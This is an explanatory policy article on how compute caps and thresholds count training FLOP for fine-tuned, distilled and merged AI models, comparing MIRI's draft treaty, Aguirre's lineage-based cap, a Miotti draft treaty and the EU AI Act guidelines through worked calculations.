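# Counting compute across distillation, fine-tuning and model merging under AI capability bans

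## Why a compute limit needs a rule for models built from other models

A compute limit is a legal rule that ties consequences for an AI model to the amount of computation used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The rule is easy to apply when one developer trains a model once, from scratch, on text that people wrote. But many models are built from other models. Developers train a finished model further, use one model's answers to teach another, or average several models into one. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a public repository of models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama, Meta's openly released model family, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

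A model built from another model gets part of its ability from computation used earlier to develop that other model. Whether the earlier computation counts can determine whether the limit applies. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that loose definitions would encourage developers to shift their computation into activities the law exempts.

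### Weights, training and derived models

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it or continue training from it without repeating the computation that produced it.

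Pre-training is the first training run and usually by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a general "base model". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens behaviour that scores highly.

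Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It uses the same operations as pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the two differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effects, and that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the pre-training run. A developer could therefore describe a very long continuation of training as fine-tuning, and the compute calculation would not show that the label was wrong.

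In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI training, uses the term only when the student learns from the teacher's raw scores for each possible next token. It treats training on the teacher's finished text as a separate technique, the use of synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos call both distillation. Under either definition, the computation behind the student consists of training the teacher, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the student.

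Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes two kinds of merging. A developer may average several checkpoints from a single run, which is common, or combine models that learned from different data in order to pool their skills. Averaging takes very little computation, so nearly everything in a merged model comes from training runs that ended before the merge. Developers can also expand a trained model by adding new parameters and then training the enlarged version. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models it was built from, including the training spent on each.

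### Why lawmakers count training compute

Regulators are concerned with what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why. The Commission found that it is not feasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model "general-purpose", whereas training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also acknowledge that this figure is "an imperfect proxy".

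The case for using compute as a proxy for capability rests on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more computation make smaller errors in predicting text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs clearly reach lower error. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same short title, add practical advantages. A developer knows the size of the model and the dataset in advance, so it can estimate compute before training starts. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Training costs also rise with compute, which keeps small developers out of scope. At an optimistic rental price, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about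 $70 million.

Testing a model's abilities would come closer to measuring what regulators want to know, but it can only be done once the model is trained. Benchmark scores are also easier to manipulate than training compute. A developer may be able to lower a model's test score without weakening the model much, whereas cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model, as Heim and Koessler point out.

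The same two writers acknowledge that compute measures risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these links is loose. Better algorithms loosen them further, because a given ability takes less compute every year. Epoch AI, writing in 2025 with policy staff from Google DeepMind, argued that newer training methods have also weakened the proxy. Their main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model given additional training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think when answering. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They acknowledge that OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o. They still expect the most capable models to come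 from the developers that spend the most, and they consider compute useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny.

Training compute is harder to justify as a proxy for ability when a model is derived from other models, because scaling laws describe models trained from scratch in a single run. Heim and Koessler observe that the published laws relate performance to pre-training compute alone, so they do not establish how a total that includes later stages would predict ability, let alone how much a student model gains from each FLOP used to train its teacher.

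### The working formulas

The standard estimate of training compute, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, takes about twice as much compute, adding another 4. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues give from a more detailed calculation, which includes the extra compute needed to process long texts.

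A model that is only writing text needs the forward pass and nothing else:

generation compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens

Generating one billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, perhaps to train a student model, takes 2 × 405 billion × 1 billion, or about 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) uses the same three-to-one ratio between training and generation compute, but cautions that such figures are for comparing compute and do not measure exactly what the hardware executed.

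Reinforcement learning involves both running models and training them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of the model's practice answers: 2 to generate the token, 2 to score it with a frozen reference copy of the model, and 6 to train on it. A statute that counts "training" compute needs to specify whether it includes all 10 or only the 6 used to update the model.

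In all these formulas, N is the number of active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count toward N.

The hardware formula approaches the same quantity from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed which a run achieves. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. No real run reaches full speed. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual utilisation for language models, and at 40% the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a larger example, a model trained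 with 370,000 hours of H100 chip time and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The H100's peak is close to 10^15 FLOP per second, so utilisation was a little under half.

The parameter and hardware formulas agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The parameter formula requires the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard, while the hardware formula requires more routine records of chip use. However, a developer that queries another company's model over the internet can't log that company's chips, so it can't use the hardware formula to count that compute.

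Both formulas count only the compute used in a run, leaving out any compute used to produce its starting weights. Two developers who process the same number of tokens through models of the same size will report the same figure, even if one started from random weights and the other from a checkpoint that took 10^25 FLOP to train. Counting that earlier compute requires a legal rule about lineage.

### Thresholds and caps

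Compute limits are either thresholds or caps. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which duties apply. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Such a model remains lawful, but its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A compute cap is the amount above which training or possessing a model is forbidden, and several proposals for banning superintelligence include one.

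An overcount under a threshold means extra paperwork for the developer, some of it expensive. Heim and Koessler would reduce even this burden by letting developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Under a cap, the same overcount makes a harmless model illegal, and the owner may have to delete it. Undercounts are also more serious under a cap. An undercounted model escapes automatic scrutiny under the EU's threshold, but the Commission can still designate it on other grounds. If a cap has no such fallback, an undercounted model is legal however capable it is.

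Most published advice on counting compute assumes a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter and closer evaluation to decide what a developer must finally do. They say crude measures should trigger only cheaper and less definitive requirements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds, which is what a cap based on compute alone does.

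Tolerances designed for thresholds do not automatically suit a cap. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of total compute, partly because thresholds work in tenfold steps, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 matters little. Under a cap, an error of that size can determine whether a model close to the limit is allowed.

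### One fine-tune, counted two ways

The compute counted for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, depends heavily on whether the count includes its parent model, Llama 3.1 405B. Training the parent took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. AllenAI's published recipe for Tülu includes a stage of preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one rated better. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 6 for training and 2 for running a frozen reference copy. For 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, that makes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Counting only the arithmetic, six or seven A100 chips at 40% utilisation could do this in a week.

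Suppose a law capped models at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Last-run counting, which includes only the most recent training run, gives the preference-tuned checkpoint a total of 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 20,000 times below the cap. Full-lineage counting, which adds up the training of every model in the lineage and counts each run once, gives the same checkpoint a total of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the cap. The preference tuning is too small to change the rounded total.

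Both ways of counting give awkward results. If only the last run counts, Tülu is lawful while its parent is banned, even though Tülu keeps nearly everything the parent learned. Preference tuning raised the model's average score across a set of tests only from 58.2 to 61.2. Counting the full lineage bans Tülu, but it also bans every other adaptation of the parent, including one a student makes in an afternoon to improve the model's Welsh.

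Banning a parent model prevents lawful tuning, since nobody may hold its weights, but the ban applies only if the parent itself exceeds the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who has a model below the cap and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would exceed the cap, so the developer trains the existing model further instead. Suppose the parent took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the second run takes 4 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^25, both runs are lawful with last-run counting, but the resulting model is unlawful with full-lineage counting because its total is 1.2 × 10^25.

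## What proposed superintelligence bans limit and how they count

Two 2025 proposals to ban superintelligence differ on whether a model's compute total includes the compute used to train the models it was derived from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement that limits the compute used in each training run. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and expects it to end in catastrophe if built with present methods. In an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre proposed capping the total compute used over a model's whole history, including the training of any other model whose outputs it learned from.

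The caps also differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists a strict cap of 10^24 FLOP for MIRI's agreement, 10^25 for a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for Aguirre's. The highest of these is a thousand times the lowest. The counting rule can matter more than that for a derived model, and in Tülu's case it changes the total about 80,000-fold.

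### MIRI's agreement limits each training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would handle reports and inspections. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. States must report planned runs above 10^22 FLOP, with the code, data and a compute estimate, and each run may start only after US and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

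Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based "or other search/learning methods". The examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. The definition covers the whole process, so it probably includes the practice answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning. In that case, all 10 FLOP per parameter per token would count, rather than only 6, but Scher and colleagues do not address this point. Chips can calculate with 8, 16 or 32 bits per number, and the agreement uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so training in 8-bit numbers does not lower the count.

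Post-training means any run that follows a model's pre-training, plus all training of models that existed before the agreement took effect. According to the commentary, the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is meant for these older models, but the wording of Article IV also covers new ones. A developer who pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning would therefore break the post-training limit, even though the total is well under 10^24. The developer could avoid this by doing the reinforcement learning earlier, since the definition of pre-training includes it when it comes before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". Whether the run is lawful then depends on when adaptation began, which cannot be determined from the compute figures.

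Each limit applies to a single run, and none of the draft articles adds runs together. Scher and colleagues may intend a cumulative count, since elsewhere in the paper they describe the restriction as one on "total training FLOP". The articles also don't define when one run ends and the next begins. A developer could post-train the same model ten times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, or 9 × 10^23 in all, without breaking either ban. The inspectors would have to stop this by refusing approval, which every run of that size needs.

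No inspectors oversee runs below 10^22 FLOP. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities has the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and Scher and colleagues calculate that it reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. It could complete fifty such runs in a year, for a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the post-training limit. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This might cover deliberately splitting a large run into smaller ones, but the article governs research and gives no method for adding up the runs.

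Existing models stay legal whatever their size, because Article IV bans training runs and no article bans holding a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. They reason that states cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but can stop them from making large changes to them. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the same team confirms that people could keep using these models and post-training them up to the 10^23 FLOP limit.

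Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 40 times the capped compute, would be one of these models. Each token of further training takes 6 × 405 billion FLOP, so 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 41 billion tokens, roughly 0.25% of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used. Tülu's preference tuning took a twentieth of the compute that would require a report, and the student's Welsh fine-tune would be unaffected too.

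### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI's team would rather limit abilities than compute, but by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, it may be too late to contain the model. A compute cap is difficult to set because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires. MIRI argues that scaling laws can't be used to work this out, partly because they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly.

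Because of that uncertainty, the team set the cap below the training compute of existing models that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake.

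The cap also has to account for better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and it believes the recent trend is much faster. It envisioned the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what had earlier taken between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The research restrictions in Article VIII are meant to slow this progress once the agreement is in force. MIRI still calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

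MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP as the reporting level because a hobbyist would not reach it by accident and models of that size had so far appeared harmless. It explains the purpose of the post-training limit but not how it arrived at 10^23 FLOP. The Technical Body could revise all three numbers, though the US or China could veto a revision. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director could change the numbers immediately for thirty days. The Technical Body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

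Making a derived model takes much less compute than making its parent, so limits on derived models need to be low, and low limits are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues assume speeds at which 100 H100s reach the post-training limit in about 12 days, and they expect smaller clusters to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities of more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. In their analysis, finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

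Later versions keep the same numbers. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats all three, and the 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues keeps 10^24 and 10^22. The counting rules also still have gaps. MIRI lists FLOP accounting among the weaknesses of its approach and says that defining the thresholds precisely will take more work.

### Distillation and merging under MIRI's agreement

No article of the agreement mentions distillation or merging, so the general definitions have to cover both.

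A distilled student is a new model, and its training is a training run. The teacher's training was a separate run, which the agreement does not add to the student's. If the teacher writes its answers in advance, generating them optimises nobody's parameters, so that compute falls outside the definition of training too. (If the teacher instead scores the student's attempts while the student trains, its compute arguably belongs to the same process.)

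A student model with 8 billion parameters uses about 6 × 8 billion FLOP per training token, so it can learn from about 208 billion tokens before it reaches 10^22 FLOP, the limit for training that needs no report. If Llama 3.1 405B generates all of those tokens, it uses 2 × 405 billion × 208 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 17 times the compute used to train the student, and the generation would probably have to happen in a monitored facility. But inspectors there look for prohibited training, and running an existing model is permitted.

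The coalition has more control above 10^22 FLOP, where developers must show inspectors all the training data, which would include the teacher's text, and may use only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. The Body could keep distillation off the list or allow it only from small teachers. But MIRI expects the list to include algorithms that predate the agreement and exclude later ones. Distillation would then be allowed, since developers already use it widely.

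Merging fits the definitions less well. Averaging the weights of two models involves no gradients and no search, so it is probably not a training run, and the compute limits would not apply to it. If a developer has software try thousands of mixtures and keep the best-scoring one, that does look like a training run, because a search sets the parameters. Even then, the count would include only the compute used for the search. The compute used to train the original models would count toward their own earlier runs, each of which might have been just below the cap.

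### Aguirre's cap follows the lineage

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. He would prohibit training or deploying any model that exceeds either limit until an international agreement lifts the cap. The running limit equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and a cluster that fast would take about 116 days to reach the training cap. US companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms.

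The accounting rules start from what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph, which contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given model output. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If some of the data came from another model, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on backwards. A developer needs a clear reason to treat an earlier computation as irrelevant, so doubtful cases count. The chain stops only "where a human has provided a significant change to the input".

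A model's training compute is the total of this graph for the network itself. Aguirre then works through the common cases:

- For a single model trained on data that people created, the total is the training compute that developers customarily report.
- For a fine-tuned model, it is the base model's total plus the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data.
- For a distilled model, it includes the training of the student and of the larger model that supplied synthetic data "or other training input".
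- If a developer trains several models and discards some on the basis of human judgment, the discarded ones do not count towards the model that is kept.

For the running limit, Aguirre uses the same graph to measure how fast the total compute behind each output, including all training, grows from one output to the next. The training compute is the same in both totals, so it cancels out, leaving approximately the speed of the cluster that runs the model.

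Under these rules the 8-billion-parameter student has a total of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it from Llama's training. That is about 4,000 times its total under MIRI's agreement. The student is still lawful, at a twenty-fifth of Aguirre's cap, and so is Tülu. Neither proposal combines a low cap with a full-lineage count. A treaty that used MIRI's cap and Aguirre's counting would be far stricter than either, and would put both models about 40 times over the limit.

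The appendix offers its method as an example, and parts of the method would need to be more precise before a prosecutor could rely on it. The largest gap is that Aguirre does not define how much human editing counts as a "significant change". A company could pay people to revise a teacher's answers before the student sees them, then argue that the teacher's 4 × 10^25 FLOP no longer counts. The rule can also count too much, because other models wrote some of the text on the web. Read strictly, it adds the training compute of each of those models to any model that learned from their text, whether or not the developer knew where the text came from.

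The rule on discarded trials also depends on human involvement. Suppose a company trains ten candidates with 2 × 10^26 FLOP each and keeps one. If an engineer chooses it, its total is 2 × 10^26. If a program chooses it automatically by comparing test scores, all ten runs affected the outcome, and the causal definition suggests a total of 2 × 10^27, twice the cap. Aguirre states only the rule for human selection, but the result for automatic selection seems to follow. The ten runs use the same compute in both cases, and a company near the cap would have good reason to have an engineer make the final choice.

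Aguirre does not mention merging either, but his definition handles it more easily than MIRI's because the training of every parent could change what the merged model produces. The natural reading is that the merged model's total includes the compute of all its parents. A base model that two parents share would be counted only once, since the graph is a set of computations.

### Earlier drafts of a global cap

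Andrea Miotti and a co-author had already drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. It would initially set a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, the number MIRI later chose, and regulation from 10^21 FLOP. States would review the moratorium level at least once a year. The prohibition is broader than MIRI's because it covers possessing, transferring and using a system above the cap as well as developing one, with no exception for existing models. It would therefore be illegal to possess Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tune it or use it as a teacher.

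For models below the cap, the treaty bases its threshold on the compute required to develop a system. A court could read that phrase to include the training of a parent or teacher model, since the system could not have been developed in the same way without it. It could equally read the phrase to cover only the compute used by the developer. The treaty has no rule for fine-tuning, distillation or merging that would settle which reading applies. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but doesn't explain how to convert the 16-bit and 8-bit operations used in current training. MIRI's "whichever is higher" rule closes this gap.

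*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI that Miotti also worked on, appears to set much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict cap of 10^27 FLOP and a regulated tier from 10^25 FLOP for a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, which is apparently this plan. Their entry for post-training is "Yes", which alone doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model's total includes its parent's compute or only the compute used for fine-tuning.

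The table compares the three proposals whose counting language is given above. Where a rule follows only from a general definition, the entry reads "not stated", followed by the likely result.

| Proposal | Cap | What is counted | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP per training run; 10^23 per post-training run | Computation that optimises parameters, run by run | Separate run with its own limit; parent's compute not added | Not stated; probably the student's run only | Not stated; plain averaging probably falls outside the limits |
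| Aguirre (Keep the Future Human) | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP per second for running | All computation that could have affected the model, back to a significant human change | Base model's total, plus fine-tuning and data preparation | Student's and teacher's training both count | Not stated; probably all parents, with shared ancestors counted once |
| Draft treaty by Miotti and a co-author | 10^24 FLOP, covering possession and use | Compute required to develop the system | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

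## How the EU AI Act counts cumulative compute

The EU AI Act already counts training compute cumulatively, though it uses the total as a threshold rather than a cap. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its ..." exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act classifies any model that has them as posing systemic risk. The quotations are from the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, which follows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

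The AI Act explains "cumulative" in Recital 111, not in its articles. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the lawmakers' reasons and help courts interpret the rules, but create no duties of their own. According to the European Commission's online text, the total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's abilities "prior to deployment". The recital lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This count is wider than MIRI's, which probably leaves out the computation used to generate training data in advance. The recital does not mention the earlier training of a teacher or parent model.

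The European Commission addressed teacher and parent models in its guidelines of July 2025, which end with an annex on counting compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, the Act's term for those who develop a model (or have one developed) and place it on the EU market under their own name. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

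### What the Commission includes and leaves out

As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It gave examples instead of a complete list, which it considered impossible because the methods are too varied and change too fast.

| Computation | Counted? | Commission's condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
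| Updating the model's own weights | Yes | Applies at every stage of training |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes data the provider later discards |
| Training behind weights that the provider merges, averages or starts from | Yes | Applies to all the weights that go into the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
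| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No | None given |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
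| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

Compute used to generate data counts even if the provider later discards some of the data, but compute used for failed experiments does not. The difference between the two can be small. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10. But if a provider tries out a way of generating data, finds that it doesn't work and discards everything, none of that compute counts. Suppose a company generates three equally large batches with different instructions and trains only on the third. The company could call the first two batches failed experiments, while an inspector could call all three a single search for good data. The inspector's description would triple the generation compute that counts, and the guidelines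 don't specify which description is correct.

The Commission does not mention failed pre-training runs. Under its general rule, a run that the provider abandons completely would not count, because it contributes only staff experience to the final model. If the provider resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the training up to that checkpoint counts, because its results are still in the weights.

Developers cannot trace every model that generated text on the web. The exclusion for public synthetic data solves this problem, which Aguirre's method leaves open. But the Commission's wording also lets a company lawfully lower its total by publishing a dataset it generated before training on it, even though the company knows exactly how much compute it used to generate the data.

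A model's cumulative compute includes the training of the model it was built from if it inherits that model's weights, but not if it only learns from its outputs. Tülu starts from Llama 3.1 405B's weights, so its total includes Llama's training and comes to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter student from the previous section learned from text that Llama generated. Its total is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, made up of 10^22 for its own training and 1.7 × 10^23 for generating the text. If the text is public, the total falls to 10^22. Neither total for the student includes Llama's own training. Aguirre's method gives the same student about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

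A high total doesn't always bring duties for the company that did the last round of training. Under the Commission's indicative test, a third party that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. AllenAI would not become one through a modification as small as Tülu's preference tuning.

The Commission also uses a narrower count for a lower threshold. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For that test, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates matters. The student therefore stays at 10^22 FLOP whether or not its training text is public, and would normally fall outside the rules for general-purpose models altogether. (The test is only indicative. If a model below 10^23 FLOP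 is exceptionally general and capable, the rules still apply.)

### A worked total for one provider

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. An in-house model with 400 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens of synthetic data. The company keeps the best 300 billion, includes them in the 14 trillion, and doesn't publish them. Reinforcement learning then uses 1.2 trillion tokens of practice answers, and supervised fine-tuning uses 20 billion tokens.

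| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data, including rejected text | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 × 100 billion × 1.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6 × 100 billion × 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The total is 4% above the threshold, although no single stage reaches it. Small changes in the counting rules would put the model below the threshold. The total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the company counted only the synthetic text it kept, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it published the dataset before training.

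The figure for reinforcement learning uses all 10 FLOP per parameter per token from the first section, including those for generating and scoring the practice answers. The European Commission does not mention practice answers in its guidelines. Counting them seems the better reading, because the model generates this unpublished text and learns from it, and the scoring also contributes to its abilities. A provider that counted only the 6 FLOP for updates would get 9.9 × 10^24 and could conclude that the threshold did not apply.

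The company does not have to count the compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter model towards the new model, because the larger model serves as a parent in distillation. If it trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the new model's entire total. The company may still have duties for the larger model. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for third parties, and a lawyer could argue that generating training data for a commercial model is such a process.

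Providers may estimate compute from chip use or from the model's architecture. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* analyses both methods. All operations count equally, whether the chips calculate with 8, 16 or 32 bits. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If the true total is 1.04 × 10^25 operations, a provider could report 8 × 10^24 and still be within the margin. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty, but the Commission does not say what happens when the margin of error includes the threshold.

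### Later versions belong to the same model

MIRI's draft limits each run without saying when one run ends and the next begins. The European Commission avoids this problem by treating everything one provider does to a model as part of a single lifecycle. The Commission starts the lifecycle at the large pre-training run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data, even if smaller experimental runs came first. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model.

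In the worked example, suppose the company published its synthetic data and released the model with a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A few months later, it improves the model with another 500 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, which takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. Calling the update a new model with a new version number would make no difference. Starting a new pre-training run from the old weights would not help either, because the compute used to produce existing weights counts towards any model that starts from them.

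This interpretation fits awkwardly with the recital, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after the first release doesn't count. The Commission could answer that the training for each update happens before the updated version reaches users. The Commission doesn't discuss this objection in the guidelines, but it tells providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, so it evidently expects later training to count.

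Under this rule, the provider must also keep one set of technical documentation current for the model's whole life and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. It does not have to start again with each update.

### Do distilled and quantised versions carry the original's total?

The European Commission mentions distillation, quantisation and merging when explaining why it interprets "model" broadly. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits so the model can run on cheaper hardware. The Commission's guidelines support counting the original model's FLOP towards every quantised version, but not towards distilled versions.

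The compute used to train a model also counts towards a quantised version of it, because the quantised version is made from the original's weights. If the original provider makes the quantised version, the lifecycle rule also treats the two as the same model. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP therefore still has a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP after its weights are rounded.

The annex's distillation rule excludes the compute used to train parent models "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This wording seems to cover a provider that distils its own model, in which case the lifecycle rule may treat parent and student as one model. Even then, the student's total need not include the parent's training compute. But if the student starts from some of the parent's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts under the rule for existing weights.

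If a company distils a small model from its own large one, and the two belong to the same lifecycle, the small model might share the large one's systemic-risk classification whatever its own compute. The Commission gives no example of this. The argument is weaker if the small model had a large pre-training run of its own, which would normally begin a new lifecycle. It doesn't apply when another company does the distilling, because the lifecycle rule covers only the original provider and those working for it.

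### When to estimate and notify

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. Companies allocate chips to a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training starts. The company in the example would have to notify the Commission at that point if it already planned the reinforcement learning, even though pre-training alone would never reach 10^25 FLOP. If it decided on the reinforcement learning later, the two weeks would start when it knew the total would reach the threshold.

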